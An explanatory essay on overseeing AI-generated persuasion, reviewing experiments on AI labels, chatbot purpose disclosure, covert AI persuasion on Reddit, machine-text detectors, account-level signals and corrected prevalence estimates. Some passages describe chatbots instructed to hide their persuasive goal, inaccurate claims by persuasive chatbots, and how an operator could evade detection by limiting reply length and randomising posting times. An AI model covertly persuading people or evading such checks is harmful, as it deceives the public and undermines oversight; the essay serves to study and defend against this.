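Do accepts that a detector score can justify a closer look but argues that it should never be enough for a finding of misconduct. Universities should publish the false positive rate they assume and consider it alongside their number of submissions and share of international students. They should also give weight to drafts, version histories and a student's ability to explain the argument. The institution, not the student, should carry the burden of proof.

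The best reason to keep detectors is that teachers will still suspect students if detectors are banned. A teacher's unaided impression is weak evidence and may reflect prejudice. A good detector can protect a wrongly suspected student by classifying the essay as human-written. If the detector misses 10% of machine-generated essays, that result cuts the odds that the essay was machine-generated by about 90%, although a student who had deliberately evaded detection would get the same benefit.

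Critics can answer that people rarely treat a flag as only one signal among several. A teacher who has seen a score of "98% AI" may read an ordinary gap in a version history as confirmation. For a student on a visa, an investigation can be a punishment in itself. Some students also have no drafts to show, because they wrote on paper or in a program that saved only the final version.

A university that keeps a detector could limit this effect by having someone examine the drafts and interview the student without knowing the score. Before making a finding, it could also require evidence that does not depend on style, such as invented references or a long passage that appeared in the document all at once. For groups in which the university has not measured the false positive rate, it would be safer to give the flag no weight.

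## Oversight of AI-generated persuasion

Oversight of AI-generated persuasion involves three tasks, only one of which requires a verdict on a single text. A reader has to judge whether one message is machine-generated, as a university does with an essay when it suspects a student. A platform such as Reddit has to decide whether to restrict an account, usually based on many posts. A regulator or researcher has to estimate how much persuasion comes from language models, which is possible even if many verdicts on individual texts are wrong.

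### Labels on a single message

Most readers can't recognise machine-generated text, but that matters less if recognising it would not protect them from being persuaded. Accurate labels are a good way to test this, because they tell readers who wrote the text without any effort on the readers' part. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a GPT-4o message supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. Some participants read that an expert AI model had written it, others read that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no author.

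Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label made a difference of 0.1 points compared with no label. The shift was about one point smaller with the AI label than with the human label, but that difference could have been due to chance. The labels also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

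Almost 95% of participants who saw the AI label believed it, whereas only 31% of those who saw no label thought that a model had written the message. The experiment can't rule out a small effect, since within the margin of error the AI label could have reduced the shift by up to 1.7 points compared with no label. Older participants reacted worse to the AI label than to the human one. Few people have firm views on the policies tested, and the messages relied on evidence. A label might matter more on a message that tells an invented personal story.

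Gallegos and colleagues point out that people's ratings of a political message don't necessarily predict whether it changes their minds. In some earlier studies, AI labels seemed to work because they lowered people's ratings of the content. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, found that labels made content seem less accurate but had limited broader effects.

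Labels can also disadvantage honest communicators. In *The disclosure dilemma* (2025), an experiment with 1,500 people, readers found public health messages less credible when the messages disclosed AI use, and they retained 17% less of the information. But when readers found out afterwards that AI use had been hidden, their trust in the source fell substantially.

### Disclosing what a chatbot is for

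Chatbots can persuade people more effectively in conversation than with a single message. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models argue for positions on 707 political issues in experiments with 76,977 British adults. A conversation with GPT-4o shifted opinions 41% more than a 200-word message by the same model. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained. The chatbots persuaded participants even though the consent form had mentioned that the study might involve talking to an AI.

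Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested disclosure directly. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults talked to the same chatbot, instructed to promote a policy with facts and evidence and to hide this goal. The accompanying information differed between participants.

| What participants saw | Average shift towards the policy (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
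| No disclosure | 12.6 |
| A prominent AI label | 13.1 |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's purpose and instructions | 6.3 |

The AI label probably failed because it gave people no new information. In all three groups, 98% to 99% said afterwards that they had talked to a chatbot. They had not known the chatbot's purpose, and learning it roughly halved its persuasive effect and made people more willing to support penalties against the campaign behind the chatbot.

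The result is limited to the 60 issues Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose, on which AI had been persuasive before, and to participants who stayed for at least two rounds of conversation. The disclosure combined the goal, the method and the order to hide the goal, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. People might also get used to such notices. A campaign could lie about its purpose, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that disclosures should be binding and open to audit. They suggest using the EU's rules on political advertising as a model. These require political advertisements to be labelled and to name their sponsors, but do not cover chatbots. The AI Act requires that people be told they are talking to an AI, which corresponds to the label that had no effect in the experiment.

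Warnings about a chatbot's faults may be less effective. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on an AI that tended to flatter users. Warnings about the flattery slightly reduced people's trust in the AI but had limited effect on how much its advice influenced them. A label that only identified it as AI changed neither.

### Persuasion by undeclared AI

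In other experiments, people did not know whether they were talking to a person. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader in text chats. Current models shifted opinions 4.6 points more than elite debaters, who had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win cash prizes. The advantage seems to come from the amount of text the AI produced. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 in about 95 seconds.

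When the researchers limited the AI to replies of human length and speed, it lost its advantage but still did as well as debaters who had trained against it. Long, instant replies are also an obvious sign of a machine. Someone running a covert operation could therefore impose the same limits to hide this sign and still have a persuader as good as a well-coached champion debater.

The effects faded with time. Among people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A single conversation may therefore matter less than repeated contact, which a platform can notice more easily than a reader can.

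The best-known test of AI persuasion outside a survey took place on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and award a "delta" to comments that change their view. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments there. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), their summary of the experiment, reports that 17% of the comments based only on the post earned deltas. The rate was 18% when the model also used personal details inferred from the poster's history, and 9% when it imitated the forum's style. About 3% of human comments earned deltas.

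Critics objected that the forum's members had not consented. The university defended its approval of the study but gave the lead researcher a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The team later abandoned the study, as The Decoder reported in *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

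The comparison with human comments is also weaker than it looks. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because users had deleted the others. Software generated 16 replies to each post and chose the best, whereas the human figure covers all direct replies by ordinary members, including careless ones. The Decoder counts 137 deltas for 1,783 AI comments, or about 8%, although the comment total may include several from the same discussion.

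According to the summary, no forum member voiced a suspicion that AI had written the comments. Some may have suspected it without saying so, but the members' silence suggests that readers' ability to recognize AI text did not protect the forum.

Recognising AI-generated text could still help people in ways that these experiments did not measure. If one operator runs 500 accounts, readers may believe that 500 people share a view. Learning that the posts have one source would correct that belief, even if the arguments remained just as persuasive. But readers can't learn this from a single post, even if it is labelled as AI-generated.

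### Short posts in 22 languages

A platform might start by running a detector on individual posts. *MultiSocial* (Macko, Kopal and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 472,097 texts in 22 languages from Telegram, Twitter, Discord, WhatsApp and Gab. People wrote about 58,000 of the texts. Seven language models, all from 2024 or earlier, produced the rest by each rewording those texts three times in succession.

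Macko and colleagues set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of human texts in the training data. The last column shows the share of machine texts that each detector must have caught to reach its published F1, assuming that it also flagged 5% of human texts in the test data.

| Detector | Training on these platforms | AUROC | Machine texts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, as a classifier | Yes | 0.98 | about 93% |
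| mDeBERTa | Yes | 0.95 | about 84% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | No | 0.74 | about 29% |
| Binoculars | No | 0.72 | about 19% |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 detector | No | 0.35 | about 3% |

Text length helps explain the weak results for statistical detectors. The median text had 9 to 18 words, depending on the platform, and these detectors' ability to separate human from machine text grows roughly with the square root of the length. Suppose the average scores of human and machine texts of 400 tokens are three standard deviations apart. The AUROC is then 0.98, and a threshold with a 1% false positive rate catches 75% of machine texts. For posts of 25 tokens, or about 18 words, the gap shrinks to 0.75 standard deviations. The AUROC falls to 0.70, and the detector catches only 6% of machine texts at the same false positive rate. Short posts are also hard for people, as the near-chance result on Arabic tweets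 suggests.

The trained classifiers' results show that short posts can still contain useful evidence. Macko and colleagues found no clear link between text length and accuracy across platforms, and posts from Discord, which had the shortest texts, were the easiest to classify. But the classifiers were trained on text from the same platforms and most of the same models. Rewording may also have left traces, such as tidier spelling, that an operator could avoid by asking for slang and typing errors.

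Classifiers did worse when their training data was less similar to the test data. Those trained only on English Telegram posts had an average AUROC of 0.96 in English, 0.81 in Arabic and 0.73 in Chinese. Training on the same number of posts in English, Spanish and Russian raised the Arabic score to 0.89 and the Chinese score to 0.86. In a test on English and Spanish, classifiers trained on Discord scored 0.82 on Twitter, while those trained on Twitter scored 0.98. A platform therefore needs labelled posts of its own, in several of its languages.

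Even the best classifier in the table is not accurate enough to justify removing individual posts. If 2% of a million posts were machine-generated, the classifier would correctly flag about 18,600 and wrongly flag 49,000, so nearly three-quarters of its flags would be wrong.

### From posts to accounts

A platform can combine evidence from many posts by the same account. Suppose a detector catches 29% of machine posts and wrongly flags 5% of human ones, as Fast-DetectGPT did by the estimate above. In 50 posts, it would flag about 14 or 15 if a model wrote them all, and two or three if a person did. Selecting accounts with at least eight flags would catch about 99% of machine accounts and wrongly select about 0.3% of human ones.

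This calculation assumes independent errors, but one person's style can trigger a detector repeatedly. If that happens in 20% of their posts, the same rule would select their account about 81% of the time. Collecting more posts would raise that percentage. A platform that serves many countries should therefore measure how often its rule wrongly selects human accounts in each language, as well as how often its detector wrongly flags posts.

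Account behaviour provides evidence that does not depend on writing style. A platform can see when accounts were created, which devices and internet connections they use, whether several of them post at the same time, and whether they keep promoting the same links. These signals work equally well for ten-word posts and for languages that have no good detector. They can reveal that one operator controls 500 accounts, which is often more important than whether a person or a model wrote the posts.

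Behaviour can mislead too. Genuine users can look coordinated when campaign volunteers post the same slogan after a meeting, or when students in a dormitory share an internet connection. A careful operator can also imitate normal behaviour. The Zurich team's software waited a random time between ten minutes and three hours before posting each reply, and its accounts earned more than 10,000 points of "karma", Reddit's measure of reputation.

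### What model providers can see

Companies that run language models have evidence that platforms lack, such as an instruction to write 200 posts as 200 different voters, or to persuade people without admitting it. The resulting posts may look harmless individually, but the request shows their purpose. The companies can close the customer's account and warn the platforms where the posts appeared.

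Some providers publish reports on misuse they have found. Hackenburg and colleagues cite Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, a news report and a company's case study for the claim that political campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly use AI to hold text conversations with the public. Misuse reports can document particular operations and methods, but they can't show how common AI persuasion is because they cover only the operations a company detected and chose to describe. A rise in reported cases could mean more misuse or a more thorough search.

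Providers also can't see what people do with downloaded models. In the 2025 persuasion experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a system to choose the most persuasive of several replies by Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. This raised the model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, at least as high as that of a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Anyone with a similar system could run it and the model on their own computer.

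| Evidence | Who has it | What it can reveal | What it can miss or get wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector scores for an account's posts | Platforms, and outsiders if the posts are public | Repeated signs of machine wording | People whose style triggers the detector |
| Account behaviour | Platforms | Several accounts with one operator | Careful operators, and real campaigns that look coordinated |
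| Prompts and customer records | Model providers | Instructions to deceive or to pose as many people | Other companies' models and downloaded ones |

Combining these kinds of evidence is more useful than adding a second detector because their errors have different causes. For example, an unusual writing style may mislead a detector, but it doesn't make someone share a device with 40 other accounts. However, platforms and providers hold the most important records, and outsiders usually have to trust what they choose to publish.

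### Correcting a flagged share

A regulator that wants to know how many political posts are machine-generated can take a random sample and run a detector on it. The share that the detector flags is not the answer, because it includes false positives and leaves out the machine posts that the detector missed. If p is the true share of machine-generated posts, then

flagged share = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

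where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Rearranging gives the correction:

true share = (flagged share − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Suppose a detector flags 8% of English posts, with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. The true share of machine-generated posts is then 0.07 / 0.89, or 7.9%. If it also flags 8% of Hindi posts, but its true and false positive rates in Hindi are 60% and 6%, the true share there is 0.02 / 0.54, or 3.7%. Machine-generated posts are therefore more than twice as common in English, even though the detector flags the same share of posts in both languages.

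Raw detection figures can just as easily suggest a difference between languages where there is none. If 5% of posts in both languages were machine-generated, the same detector would flag 5.5% of the English posts and 8.7% of the Hindi ones. A regulator that compared these figures might start looking for a nonexistent influence operation in Hindi. Comparisons between languages therefore require the detector's false positive and false negative rates for each language.

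The correction is only as reliable as those error rates, and the false positive rate is critical when machine-generated posts are rare. Suppose the 6% false positive rate for Hindi came from a test on 500 human posts. The true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 8%, so the true share of machine-generated posts could be between zero and about 7%. Posts from before 2022 can provide a larger human sample. The true positive rate is harder to measure because nobody knows which models and prompts produce covert posts.

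An estimate for Reddit shows how much can depend on a detector's error rates. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites work by Sun and colleagues, who used a trained classifier to estimate that around 2.5% of 982,000 posts from January 2022 to July 2024 were machine-generated. If 2.5% was the share of posts flagged, with no correction for errors, the true share would be 1.7% for a classifier that caught 90% of machine-generated posts and wrongly flagged 1% of human-written ones. With rates of 60% and 0.1%, it would be 4%. With a false positive rate of 2.5%, there might have been no machine-generated posts.

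### A corrected estimate for the web

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* estimates that in August 2026, 24% of web pages contained text that AI had generated or edited, after correcting for detector errors that vary with language, type of website and length. The study combined two detectors in a statistical model, but the simple formula can show roughly what its main detector, the open version of Pangram, would have flagged without correction.

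| Pages | True positive rate | False positive rate | Published corrected share | Share the detector would flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 72% | 4.5% | 32.8% | about 27% |
| English and another language | 72% | 28.5% | 20.2% | about 37% |
| No English | 36% | 1% (assumed) | 17.0% | about 7% |

A raw count would make AI text seem most common on bilingual pages, mainly because the detector often flags human text there as AI. It would also make AI text seem about four times as common on English pages as on pages without English, but after the correction it is about twice as common.

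The figure for pages without English is the least certain. The 1% false positive rate in the table comes from test texts, and the rate on real pages may be higher. The true positive rate comes from texts by models of around 2023, in languages that did not include French, Spanish or Japanese. More than half of the non-English pages were in languages missing from the study's test collections. If the detector caught 50% of machine-generated pages rather than 36%, the 7% in the table would correspond to a true share of about 12% instead of 17%. Pangram's commercial detector caught 71% of the same non-English test texts, so a better measurement is possible, but it was too expensive to run on all 5.1 million pages.

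Even a perfect estimate of this kind would not measure persuasion, because it counts a hairdresser's opening hours the same way as a party's attack on its rival. It also gives every page equal weight, however many people read it. AI text was on 27.5% of pages from the least connected websites but only 11.6% of pages from the most connected ones, such as large platforms and institutions. A study of persuasion would first have to identify political or commercial appeals, then weight each one by how many people saw it. Independent researchers would need access to the platforms' audience figures to do this.

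### Oversight without verdicts on single texts

When nobody can reliably tell whether a single post is machine-generated, rules can focus on the people and organisations behind it. A regulator could require a campaign that uses a chatbot to disclose its sponsor and the chatbot's written instructions. The regulator could also inspect those instructions and test the chatbot without warning. The experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr gives some reason to expect that a duty to disclose would protect people better than an AI label, at least when the campaign complies.

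Regulators can also check whether claims are true, whoever wrote them. In the 2025 persuasion experiments, about 16% of the chatbots' claims were inaccurate on average, and almost 30% were in the most persuasive setups. Readers are a poor safeguard against false claims. In the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether people felt their partner had lied. Automated fact-checking agreed well with professional fact-checkers in the 2025 experiments. The most persuasive chatbots made about 22 claims per conversation, so 50 test conversations would give a regulator roughly 1,100 claims to check.

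Covert operations won't disclose their sponsors, so platforms have to rely on evidence about the accounts. A detector can help them decide which accounts to examine, but removing one should require separate evidence, such as shared devices or a provider's warning. The owner should be able to see the reasons and appeal. Platforms could publish how many appeals succeed in each language, which would show whether speakers of Hausa or Hindi lose accounts by mistake more often than speakers of English.
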